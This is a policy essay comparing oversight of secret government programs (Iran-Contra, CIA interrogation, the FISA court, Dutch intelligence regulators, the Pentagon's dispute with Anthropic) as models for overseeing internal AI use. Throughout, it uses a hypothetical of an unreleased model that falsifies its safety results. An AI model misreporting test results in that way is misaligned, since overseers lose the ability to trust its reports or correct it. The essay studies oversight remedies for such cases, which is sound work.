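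In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's most important components had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency's headquarters. A prototype of the whole system had been renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks was now "Topsail". Three weeks earlier, Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against the program, had asked at a public hearing whether its projects were continuing elsewhere. Michael Hayden, the deputy director of national intelligence, said he would prefer to answer in closed session.

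Unlike the Contra operation, this probably broke no law. Congress voted publicly to kill the program, and anyone who read the statute in 2003 could see that it had spared something. But only people with access to the annex could find out what, and only cleared people could check the limits on use. A weakness of the classified annex as a remedy is that Congress can use it to quietly continue a program as well as to cut one.

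### When the money belongs to an AI company

These cases apply fairly directly to an AI project that the government pays for. If an intelligence agency were training its own model and the committees found falsified safety results, Congress could deny the project funds. The law would have to cover the project's components as well as its name, since code, staff and trained models can move to another budget line as easily as Topsail did. It might also have to ban use of the model. In 2026 Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. This was not improper, but a ban on spending might not stop an agency from using a model it got for free.

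When a company pays for its own research, Congress can pressure it only through the government's purchases. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how much pressure a customer that large can apply.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest account. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make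 possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

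Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

The measures put far more pressure on Anthropic than the contract alone could have. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic was still warning investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

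The Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic to remove safety restrictions. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not say it was unsafe or insecure. The day after the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Congress had little part in the decision. The law Hegseth cited required him to notify congressional committees and to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He notified the committees, but his letters didn't describe any alternatives he had considered.

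### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin considered one of them, section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin's findings undercut the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Once the company had delivered a model, it couldn't change the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The government eventually argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that officials' real aim was to punish the company for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. She left the Pentagon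 free to choose another supplier.

The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the government has done much better in court under it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by 2 to 1. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority didn't require a hostile motive and that the risk could come from "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

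The rulings are partly compatible because the 2018 law has a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

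On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remained in force while the request was pending.

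In her September dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing terms the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon contract at about that time, must have noticed how the government had treated its rival.

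Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable case for the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to stop Anthropic's other customers from buying.

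Officials with this power can use it for whatever they want, which is a problem for a cleared overseer. A secretary who wants fewer restrictions could ignore a finding that a model had falsified its safety results, or use the finding as an excuse to punish a company that had annoyed him for other reasons. Companies that expect this will be less willing to give the overseer access.

### Would losing contracts stop internal use?

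An exclusion would probably not halt a company's internal AI work. It restricts what the government and its contractors use, but leaves the company free to use its own models for its own research. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and the company announced the model in April with one designation still in force. Lin had blocked the wider measures by then, so this case doesn't show how the company would have responded to the full pressure, but neither designation required it to stop using Mythos internally.

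Hegseth's announcement of 27 February might have cut off Anthropic's computing power, if he could have enforced it. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on computers belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which also supply the military. Read literally, the ban on doing business with Anthropic would have forced these companies to choose between Anthropic and the military. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that the government backed away from that reading in court. Lin held that section 3252 gave Hegseth no such authority. Cutting off a company's computing power would also shut down its ordinary products, which is far more than an overseer worried about one internal model would need.

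A buyer may also be unable to stop using a model quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos. Officials who rely on a model have reason to play down a problem that would force them to give it up.

A more promising approach would be for Congress to set the terms in advance. It could bar agencies from buying models from any developer that refused to admit a cleared overseer, or that kept using a model internally after the overseer found a serious problem. This would be a lawful use of the power of the purse if Congress wrote the condition carefully and applied it to every supplier. It might work well on a company that depended on government customers.

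The company in the earlier hypothetical, by contrast, could give up a contract worth $100 million a year and keep using the model. Its leaders are so worried about falling behind their rivals that they may think the loss is worth it.

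## Referring a secret program to prosecutors: Iran-Contra and CIA interrogation

The risk of prison might deter executives who would keep a model running even if they lost a government contract over it. But in the United States, a criminal referral usually goes to the Justice Department, which can ignore it and may already have approved the secret program.

### Who refers, and what prosecutors do about it

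The Inspector General Act requires an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to report to the Attorney General on finding reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law. The Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel that President Ford created in 1976, has also had a duty to report, but President Bush cancelled that duty in February 2008 and President Obama restored it the following year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The Washington Post, as quoted by the legal research blog beSpacific, found that the board sent the Attorney General no reports of legal violations in the first five and a half years of Bush's counterterrorism effort. The same board's lawyer had advised that the Boland Amendment didn't apply to the National Security Council's staff.

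Congressional committees may refer a case but don't have to. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Criminal Referrals by Congress* (2022) describes an informal process with no standard of proof, in which a single member can write a referral letter. A referral can't compel a prosecution, partly because it hasn't passed both chambers and gone to the President, the steps the Supreme Court required in *Chadha*. It may still influence prosecutors by giving them new evidence or, if it is public, by putting pressure on them to act. A cleared overseer usually can't rely on public pressure.

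Co-Equal's *Congressional Criminal Referrals Precedents* (2022) lists 183 people and organisations that Congress has referred since 1922. Prosecutors indicted 37 percent of them, though they might have charged some without a referral. The list comes from public records and press reports, so it probably misses most secret referrals. It also leaves out 1,121 federal employees whom a House committee chairman accused in 1941 of wanting to overthrow the government. The Attorney General called those referrals "clearly unfounded".

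### Iran-Contra: fourteen people charged

The Iran-Contra prosecutions began with a request from Attorney General Edwin Meese, not a referral from an overseer. Meese asked for an outside prosecutor in December 1986, after the arms sales had become public. A panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel, under a law for cases in which the Justice Department might have a conflict of interest. Walsh wrote in his office's *Concluding Observations* that Meese had by then become, in effect, the President's defence lawyer, and that officials had already destroyed crucial documents.

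Walsh charged 14 people. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Defendants | Main offences or charges |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea, then probation | Carl Channell, Richard Miller, Albert Hakim, Richard Secord | Conspiracy to defraud the government (Channell and Miller), supplementing North's salary (Hakim), lying to Congress (Secord) |
| Conviction at trial, then prison | Thomas Clines | Tax offences |
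| Conviction or guilty plea, then a pardon | Elliott Abrams, Alan Fiers, Clair George, Robert McFarlane | Lying to Congress or withholding information from it |
| Conviction at trial, which judges set aside | Oliver North, John Poindexter | Obstructing Congress, among others |
| Pardon before trial | Duane Clarridge, Caspar Weinberger | Perjury and false statements |
| Dismissal over classified evidence | Joseph Fernandez | False statements to investigators |

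Clines was the only defendant who went to prison. Five private citizens had convictions that survived the appeals and pardons, but none of the nine government officials charged did. President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned six of the officials on Christmas Eve 1992, twelve days before Weinberger, the former defence secretary, was due to stand trial.

### How testimony to Congress undid two convictions

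In 1987 the congressional committees investigating the affair made North and Poindexter testify under "use immunity". A witness with this immunity can't refuse to answer for fear of incriminating himself. In return, prosecutors can't use his answers, or anything they learn from them, against him unless he lies. Walsh had warned Congress in April that immunity might make a later prosecution impossible. North testified for six days in July, live on national television.

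Walsh tried to keep his case separate from the congressional testimony. He put witnesses' accounts on record before the hearings and shielded his staff from the testimony. The court excused every potential juror who remembered it. In May 1989 the jury convicted North on three of twelve counts.

The D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in July 1990 in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North*. The majority accepted that Walsh's staff had not misused the testimony. But the witnesses had seen it, and if it had refreshed their memories, the prosecution was using North's words against him. The trial judge would have to check the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Walsh decided this would be too difficult, and the judge dismissed the case in September 1991.

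Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, pointed out that North's lawyers couldn't identify a single piece of tainted testimony. She thought the new procedure would make it "virtually impossible" to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity.

An appeals court reversed Poindexter's convictions two months later, largely because of North's testimony. North said he couldn't separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge thought North was lying to help his former boss, and made him testify. In *United States of America v. John M. Poindexter*, Judge Ginsburg (1991) held that the trial judge's disbelief didn't matter, because the prosecution still had to prove that Poindexter's testimony hadn't influenced North. Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that future defendants would need only "a well timed case of amnesia".

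Walsh accepted that Congress could put informing the public ahead of convicting anyone. In the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, he advised Congress to look first for a less guilty witness who could supply the same facts. Prosecutors normally give immunity to someone who can incriminate a superior, but North and Poindexter incriminated themselves and largely cleared their superiors.

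A cleared overseer has an advantage here because far fewer future witnesses would hear testimony given in a closed session. The overseer would still be wise to consult prosecutors before compelling a suspect to testify.

### The Classified Information Procedures Act

A defendant in a national security case may say that he can't defend himself without revealing secrets in open court. Sometimes that is true, but sometimes he is using barely relevant secrets to get the charges dropped, a tactic known as "graymail". Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 so that judges could settle the question before trial.

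The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains the procedure. The defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to reveal. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether it is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government can offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the facts. The substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge rejects it, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must accept that decision but can then dismiss some or all of the charges.

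This works fairly well when the government wants a conviction, but in the Iran-Contra cases the administration that held the secrets had opposed the most important charge.

That charge accused North and three others of conspiring to defraud the United States by running a covert operation in defiance of legal limits. The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, had ruled that this was a crime. But the intelligence agencies had a list of facts, known in the courtroom as the "drop-dead" list, that they would not release even if the case collapsed. The disputed material included the names of Latin American countries whose role was already public. Walsh sent Attorney General Richard Thornburgh press reports to prove this and offered to make his case in person. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, officials met without him in the White House Situation Room in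 December 1988 and refused to release the information. Walsh dropped the conspiracy charge and a related theft charge to save the rest, so no jury ever decided whether the operation itself was a crime.

Walsh lost his entire case against Fernandez, the CIA's former station chief in Costa Rica, whom he had charged with lying to a presidential commission and to the CIA's inspector general. Fernandez wanted to name three programs that the agency had run in Costa Rica as part of his defense, and to give the locations of three of its stations and other facilities in Latin America. The judge rejected a proposal to refer to the sites by number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Issues Delay Ex-CIA Man's Trial*. In November 1989 Thornburgh forbade the disclosure, and the judge dismissed the case within days. No Attorney General had ended a prosecution this way before. Walsh accused Thornburgh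 of protecting "fictional secrets", the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

Thornburgh may have had a point about the sites, because official confirmation of a CIA station can embarrass its host country even after newspapers have named it. Walsh's complaint about who decides is stronger, because the Act sets no standard for the Attorney General's decision and no court can review it. Judges appointed Walsh under the independent counsel law, which expired in 1999. Today the Attorney General usually appoints a special counsel and can also remove him for cause.

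### CIA interrogation: the department had approved it

After 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the CIA that it could lawfully use a set of brutal interrogation techniques on terrorism suspects. That advice made it very hard for the department to prosecute anyone for using them.

In January 2008 the Department of Justice assigned John Durham, a federal prosecutor from Connecticut, to investigate the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. The department later announced that he had decided not to bring charges over the tapes, but by then his assignment had expanded to the interrogations themselves. Attorney General Eric Holder (2009) disclosed in *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder Regarding a Preliminary Review* that an internal report had recommended re-examining several interrogation cases that prosecutors had declined. He asked Durham to review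 whether interrogators had broken the law, but ruled out prosecuting anyone who had followed the department's legal advice in good faith. Durham therefore looked mainly for techniques that the department had not approved.

He examined possible CIA involvement with 101 detainees and recommended full criminal investigations into two deaths. On 30 August 2012 the Department of Justice closed both investigations without charges. Its *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation* said that the admissible evidence would not be enough to win and sustain a conviction, and that the inquiry had not been intended to settle whether the conduct was proper.

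There is a good argument for Holder's limit. It would be unfair to jail an interrogator for doing what the government's lawyers had told him was legal, and officials would stop trusting legal advice if prosecutors could later disregard it. But the limit meant that a referral could not lead to prosecution for the approved techniques, which were the centre of the program. Even for the unapproved conduct, a final answer took eight years from 2004, when the CIA's inspector general finished a report that became one of Durham's sources.

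### When the overseer becomes the suspect

The Senate committee's investigation of the interrogation program led to two referrals from inside the CIA in early 2014, one accusing CIA employees and the other accusing the Senate staff conducting the investigation.

The staff had reviewed 6.2 million pages on a CIA-run computer network at a CIA facility. They found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported the committee's criticisms, and took a printed portion to their Senate offices because the CIA had previously removed documents from the network. In January 2014 the CIA told Feinstein that it had searched the committee's part of the network to see whether her staff had the review.

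The CIA's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department on 30 January. The agency's acting general counsel then sent the department a report alleging that the Senate staff may have committed crimes. He had been the chief lawyer for the CIA unit that ran the interrogation program, and the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, told the Senate she saw his report as "a potential effort to intimidate this staff".

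The Justice Department declined to investigate either side, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA-Senate intelligence dispute won't lead to criminal investigation* (2014). Three weeks later, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. It also concluded that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual support, because its author had received inaccurate information. An executive order requires the agency to report possible crimes, so the accusation may have been a mistake rather than a plot. But a lawyer with so much at stake should have let someone else decide whether to make it.

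The Senate staff spent months as potential suspects because they had worked on the CIA's computers under access rules that the two sides interpreted differently. An embedded assessor at an AI company could easily face the same problem. If the assessor copied a training log that the company considered off limits, the company could allege unauthorised computer access or theft of trade secrets. Feinstein could defend her staff from the Senate floor, and the Speech or Debate Clause gave them some protection for legislative work. A private assessor has neither protection, and would need a written right to copy evidence and keep it somewhere the company doesn't control.

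### Which crime did the AI company commit?

In the earlier hypothetical, an unreleased model falsified safety results, and the company's leaders kept using it after an overseer told them about the falsification. If the overseer referred the case, prosecutors would probably start by looking for a lie.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to the government about something material. Ginsburg's ruling confirmed that officials could face punishment under it for lying to Congress, and a 1996 amendment expressly covers statements to congressional investigations. Managers who sent the model's false figures to a federal agency while believing them committed no crime under this law. Sending the same figures after the overseer had shown them the raw logs would be a crime. Keeping quiet usually wouldn't be, unless another law required them to report.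 Section 1001 doesn't normally cover lies to a private assessor, because the assessor isn't part of the government.

Securities fraud law has a similar gap. A company that told investors its internal models had passed their safety tests, when its leaders knew the results were false, could face charges. Saying nothing would be less risky, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission doesn't violate the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose more, but it could describe the problem as a risk in its prospectus and keep using the model.

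Falsified tests have led to criminal investigations. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman found that Army and company inspectors at an aircraft engine factory in Ohio had falsified test reports and forged documents. Co-Equal recounts that the committee referred the evidence to the Justice Department, which convened a grand jury. However, the customer for those engines was the military, while the model in the hypothetical has no customers to deceive.

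The company's most worrying act, continuing to use the model, is not in itself a federal crime. General state laws against recklessly endangering people might apply in theory. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was serious and that the leaders consciously ignored it, even though the leaders sincerely thought it small and experts might disagree. Congress could create a specific offence, and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, includes criminal penalties.

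This gap also limits what the overseer can safely tell prosecutors. Under a 2016 federal law, a person can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who has found a danger but doesn't suspect a violation can't rely on that protection.

### Punishing the company without stopping the model

Even a strong case would probably take years. The press had exposed the Iran-Contra operation well before Walsh indicted North in March 1988. The CIA's interrogation program ended in January 2009, and Durham was still investigating it in 2012. In that time, an AI company could train several new models and use the suspect model for much of the work.

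The tobacco litigation shows how long a case against private companies can last. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that they didn't believe their products were addictive. Internal documents suggested otherwise, and members of Congress twice asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation. According to Co-Equal, the department convened five grand juries, then filed a civil racketeering suit in 1999 against five of the companies. A judge ruled against them in 2006 and ordered them to disclose the health risks better, but they could still sell cigarettes.

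Politics may also affect whether prosecutors act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025) notes that when the Justice Department dropped its case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, some members of Congress asked whether he had promised help with immigration enforcement in return. An AI company's chances of being charged could likewise depend on its relations with the administration.

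The best argument for referral is deterrence. A manager who might go to prison has a reason not to pass on figures he knows are false, however much the company wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Prosecutors can also postpone or drop charges in return for changes at a company, including the appointment of an outside monitor. As part of such a deal, they could ask an AI company to stop using a particular model. But they would first need a charge that the company feared losing at trial, and the leaders in the hypothetical can keep using the model without giving them one, as long as they don't lie about it.

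## Secret overseers who can say stop: the US surveillance court and the Dutch regulators

Some overseers of secret work don't have to wait for a crime, as prosecutors do, because the work needs their permission before it can begin. The United States has had such a body, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, since 1978, and the Netherlands has had a stricter one since 2018. Both work in secret and can give orders that bind an intelligence agency.

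### A court that usually hears one side

The surveillance court consists of ordinary federal judges whom the Chief Justice assigns to it for up to seven years. The government asks their permission for certain kinds of surveillance, such as tapping a suspected spy's phone in the United States. The suspect can't object because the surveillance must be kept secret from him. Since 2015 the law has required the judges to appoint a cleared outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they think it inappropriate. In the two cases below they heard only from the government.

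For large programs, the court approves a set of rules for a limited time. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute authorises, so an agency that ignores the court takes a legal risk. The agency may also need the court's order to make a phone company hand over its data.

### 2009: the phone records

In May 2006 the court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA daily records of who had called whom. Nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The judges allowed this on the condition, proposed by the government, that analysts search the records only with phone numbers for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. The permission came up for renewal about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted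 information]*.

On 15 January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this condition from the start. Every day its computers compared the new records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton.

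The violation had gone on for more than two and a half years, partly because the NSA had wrongly told the court in its first report, in August 2006, that every foreign number on the list met the standard. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the error, and the NSA repeated it in every later report. The agency explained that the people reviewing the draft had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Some staff had also believed that the rule covered only records already in the archive, not those just arriving. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity".

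On 28 January, Walton also asked the government why the officials responsible for checking the program hadn't noticed (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). In its February reply, the government admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate, but asked him to leave the permission unchanged because it was already fixing the problem (U.S. government, 2009).

Walton had reason to doubt the fixes. Thirty-one analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers in April 2008 without realising that they were searching those records. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. That winter, two analysts searched with another 280 unapproved numbers. Then, on 18 February 2009, the agency discovered that a second automated tool had been breaking the rule since 2006.

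On 2 March, four days before the permission was due to expire, Walton ruled that the privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He still let the NSA collect the records because the government had repeatedly told the court they were vital to national security, and he thought stopping the collection "would not be prudent". But he barred analysts from searching the records. The government had to ask the court for permission to search each number or, if someone's life was in imminent danger, search first and notify the court by 5 pm on the next business day. Technicians could still use the database to repair it. He also ordered the FBI's director to explain the program's value under oath, since after nearly three years the government had cited only three preliminary investigations that began with the program's tips.

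The NSA took about six months to satisfy him. At the end of April it found that analysts were still searching and storing records in ways the rules forbade, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That summer the government admitted that the NSA had put some search results in a database open to other intelligence agencies. The NSA finished reviewing the whole system in July, and in September the court let analysts choose numbers for themselves again. The collection continued during those months and afterward, until Congress ended it in 2015.

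### 2011: the internet bundles

Two years after Walton's order, Judge John Bates received a similar admission. Under section 702, a 2008 addition to the surveillance law, the NSA was collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. The court reviewed the NSA's procedures about once a year but didn't approve individual targets. About 91 percent of the internet communications came directly from internet companies. The rest came from "upstream" collection, which intercepts data as it travels across the internet.

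On 2 May 2011 the government told the court for the first time that its upstream equipment often couldn't pick out single messages. It collected whole "transactions", such as a view of someone's inbox with many emails, where only one might mention a target. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved the section 702 program in 2008. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* that October, Bates complained that this was the third "substantial misrepresentation" about a major program in less than three years.

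Bates had 30 days to rule but took five months. The government twice asked for more time to gather information, and he then gave himself a further extension. By law, the NSA could continue its existing collection during the delay.

He used some of that time to get the NSA to count how often it collected messages between people who were all inside the United States, which the law didn't allow it to collect intentionally. The agency was collecting about 26.5 million upstream transactions a year, too many to check, so its staff read a random sample of 50,440. Of these, 5,081 contained several messages, and ten of those included a purely domestic message.

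Bates then asked about transactions with only one message, which the NSA hadn't examined for purely domestic messages. The NSA never gave him an estimate, but said such messages should be no more common there than among the bundles. The court therefore calculated a ceiling itself. Ten of the 5,081 bundles reviewed, or 0.197 percent, had contained a purely domestic message. Single messages made up about 90 percent of upstream collection, or roughly 11.9 million in six months, and 0.197 percent of that is about 23,000. The NSA might be collecting as many as 46,000 purely domestic single messages a year, on top of the 2,000 to 10,000 bundles that contained one.

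On 3 October Bates ruled that part of the program violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He accepted that the NSA lacked the technology to avoid collecting the bundles, but he objected to how it handled them afterwards. Unless an analyst happened to recognise a domestic message, the agency could keep the whole bundle for five years or more without marking it as a bundle. He gave the government 30 days to correct this or stop collecting bundles from anyone it didn't know to be a target.

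The NSA's *FAA Certification Renewals with Caveats*, an internal note, told staff that collection from the internet companies could continue as before. The government submitted stricter rules within the 30 days, and the court accepted them on 30 November. Only on 25 September 2012 did the court conclude that the government had resolved the deficiencies, Courthouse News reported. Upstream collection continued in the meantime.

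A third program did stop, though no judge ordered it to. Since 2004 the court had let the NSA collect records of internet communications. In 2009 the agency found that virtually every record included data the court hadn't authorised. When the permission came up for renewal that October, the government reported a possible violation and told the court that the NSA had already stopped collecting and searching, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (October 2009)*. The program stayed off until Bates approved a new version the following year.

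### The Dutch system: one body to approve, another to stop

The Netherlands divides this work between two bodies, usually known by their Dutch initials. TIB decides whether the civilian and military intelligence services may begin an operation, and CTIVD checks what they do during and after it.

A service that wants to hack a computer or tap a phone first needs its minister's approval. TIB, made up of two members with experience as judges and one technical expert, then reviews that approval. It checks whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the paperwork is complete. If TIB says no, the operation can't start. Permission usually lasts three months, and the services have resubmitted some operations every three months for years. In an emergency, a service can start with only the minister's approval,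 but TIB reviews the case afterwards and can rule the approval unlawful. If it does, the service must destroy whatever it has gathered.

TIB judged 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of them, or 4.5 percent, unlawful. It refused some for carelessness, such as leaving out required information. The services corrected and resubmitted almost 70 percent of the rejected requests, which TIB then approved. TIB never approved the other 60. With 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million, TIB handled about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's approval.

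CTIVD has better access than most overseers. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes direct access to the services' computer systems and says the services' staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. But for most of the services' work, it can only advise. A temporary law in force since July 2024 lets it end certain operations or order data destroyed, mainly in investigations of countries that run cyberattacks against the Netherlands. In return, the services need TIB's prior approval less often. For example, they can add a target's new phone number to a running operation without asking TIB again, but CTIVD can then make them stop. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

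As of December 2025, CTIVD had never used this power. CTIVD (2025) told parliament that a binding ruling was a last resort and that milder interventions had been enough, partly because the services knew it had a "stick behind the door". The interior and defence ministers confirmed in a letter that there had been no binding ruling (Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie, 2025). But CTIVD had had little chance to use the power. It was short of office space and staff and couldn't exercise the power in full until October 2025, and the services invoked the temporary law in only 1.5 percent of their requests to TIB that year.

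Two disputes give some support to CTIVD's explanation. In December 2023 CTIVD told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. It couldn't give a binding ruling, and the ministers disagreed with its view. It complained to parliament in February 2025, and in talks later that year the services said they were still drafting a policy. The other dispute concerns automated analysis of intercepted data, which the temporary law puts under CTIVD's binding supervision. The services disagree with their overseers about what the law allows, but they have held off using the power until someone settles the question.

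In the only appeal so far, the Council of State overturned a TIB refusal in May 2025 because TIB had misunderstood how much the minister was permitting and how the service would filter the data. The case shows the value of allowing appeals, since even a specialist body with full clearance got the facts wrong. But TIB now writes much longer rulings in case of an appeal, which delays some of them. The ministers complained that a few had taken more than four weeks, and they want a legal deadline.

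TIB has also taken steps to keep an operation running. In 2025 a service applied under the temporary law to renew an operation that had been running for years. TIB expected to refuse, and worried that the operation would have to stop during an appeal. It suggested that the service apply under the older law instead, and approved that request immediately. TIB said it had national security in mind. Walton made a similar choice in 2009 when he restricted the searches but let the collection continue.

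### Why agencies obey, and what the judges missed

Requiring renewal puts the burden on the agency. A congressional committee that wants to cut off money has to win a vote in both chambers, whereas a court that has stopped trusting an agency can decline to renew its permission. This works only if the permission lapses without renewal. In 2011 the law kept the old permission in force while Bates deliberated, so the NSA had no reason to hurry.

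Both sets of violations came to light because the government had to report them, though it did so years late. At least in the phone records case, the main cause of the delay seems to have been confusion rather than concealment. A duty to report can't give overseers information that the agency itself doesn't have.

It also matters that the NSA accepted the court's authority, because Walton had no inspectors at the agency to see whether analysts had stopped searching, and much of what he learned about later violations came from the NSA itself. But the government hasn't always gone to the court. The NSA wiretapping program that had troubled Senator Rockefeller ran without the court's approval from 2001 until early 2007.

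Critics of the surveillance court often point out how rarely it refuses applications. The Justice Department's annual reports to Congress list 11 refusals among more than 33,900 applications from 1979 through 2012. The figure is a little unfair, because the government often changes or withdraws an application when a judge objects. Walton told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially after the court's questions. TIB's figures show the same pattern of agencies correcting requests and resubmitting them.

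The court's dependence on the government is harder to explain away. Walton himself wrote that the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the program. Hearing only one side may also have led the judges into legal error. They approved the phone records program dozens of times, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court that had heard from both sides ruled that Congress had never authorised it. The plaintiffs could sue only because of Snowden's leak.

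### A renewable permit for internal AI use

An equivalent for AI would start with a law requiring developers to get permission before using a model above a set capability for their own work. The developer would apply in secret to a court or specialist board, listing the tasks the model would do, the systems it could reach and how staff would monitor it, and attaching safety test results. The permission might last three months, during which the developer would have to report any violation. The work would then have to stop unless the court or board renewed the permission.

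With a renewable permit, nobody would have to prove a crime to stop the company in the earlier hypothetical. The company would have to apply for renewal within three months, admit that the model had falsified its safety results, and persuade a judge to let it keep using the model. Hiding the problem in its application would be a crime.

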